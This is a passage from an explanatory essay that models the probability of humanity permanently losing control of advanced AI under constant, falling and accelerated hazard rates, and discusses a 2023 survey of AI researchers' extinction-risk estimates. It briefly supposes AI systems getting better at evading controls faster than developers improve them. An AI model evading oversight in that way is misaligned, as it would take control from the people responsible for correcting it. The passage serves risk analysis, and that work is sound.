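| 1,000 | 0% | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| For ever | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

Hellman's reasoning applies to the constant hazard, and he rightly concludes from it that people have to keep reducing the risk. If the hazard halves every ten years, the total hazard over all time never exceeds 0.29, so the chance of never losing control is exp(−0.29), or about 75%.

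Loss of control can be inevitable even if the hazard keeps falling. In the fourth column, the hazard drops to 1% after ten years and 0.2% after ninety, and continues towards zero, but too slowly for the total to level off. Loss is therefore mathematically inevitable. But the chance of keeping control takes about 220,000 years to fall to 14%, compared with a century under a constant hazard of 2%. An inevitable loss can be so distant that it should hardly affect anyone's plans.

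A short record can't show which column applies. The chance of going ten years without a loss is 82% with a constant hazard and 87% with a halving one, so ten such years would barely help to distinguish them. Evidence about what changes the hazard is more useful. The hazard should fall if engineers learn from accidents, as they did with naval aircraft, or if developers can test their precautions. It should rise if more people get the technology, or if AI systems get better at evading controls faster than developers improve those controls.

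Rapid progress could change the calculation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. In its thought experiment, the last century happens ten times as fast, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

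If everything accelerated tenfold, including precautions, the hazard would start at 20% a year and halve every year, and the chance of keeping control forever would still be 75%. But if the hazard started at 20% a year and precautions still took ten years to halve it, that chance would fall to about 6%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers this kind of uneven acceleration likely, because people and institutions can't speed up as much as research can.

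Delay can help for the same reason. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people can delay a technology, but treat this as making little difference to where humanity ends up. Suppose safety research halves the hazard every ten years, whether or not anyone has built the dangerous system. Waiting ten years before building it would raise the chance of never losing control from 75% to 87%. Waiting would help much less if researchers could learn only by working with the system itself.

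The formula also assumes that the loss is permanent. If people can recover control, they may lose it many times and still have it nearly all the time. A company that loses operational control once every five years and takes a month to recover it is in control about 98% of the time. Losing control at some point is practically inevitable for such a company, but whether that matters depends on how much damage the system can do in a month.

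### What AI researchers expect

Nobody can measure the hazard for advanced AI, so people often ask experts. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. They asked some of the researchers how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power. The median answer was 10%, and the mean was about 19%.

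Other respondents estimated the chance of the same disaster from AI advances of any kind. Their median was only 5% and their mean about 16%. If both groups held similar views, these estimates should have been at least as high as the first group's, because inability to control AI is only one way AI could cause the disaster. The two groups were different people, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording of the question probably had a large effect on the answers.

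The researchers asked another group about the next 100 years, and the median answer was again 5%. Spread evenly over a century, that is a hazard of about 0.05% a year, a fortieth of the starting figure in the table. Probably few respondents had an even spread in mind, since many expected AI to change a great deal within a few decades.

Only about 15% of the researchers Grace and her colleagues contacted took part, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds. But the median estimate was 10%, which is far from inevitable. That estimate was for permanent disaster for humanity, so a researcher who gave it could still expect every developer to lose exclusive possession of its models.
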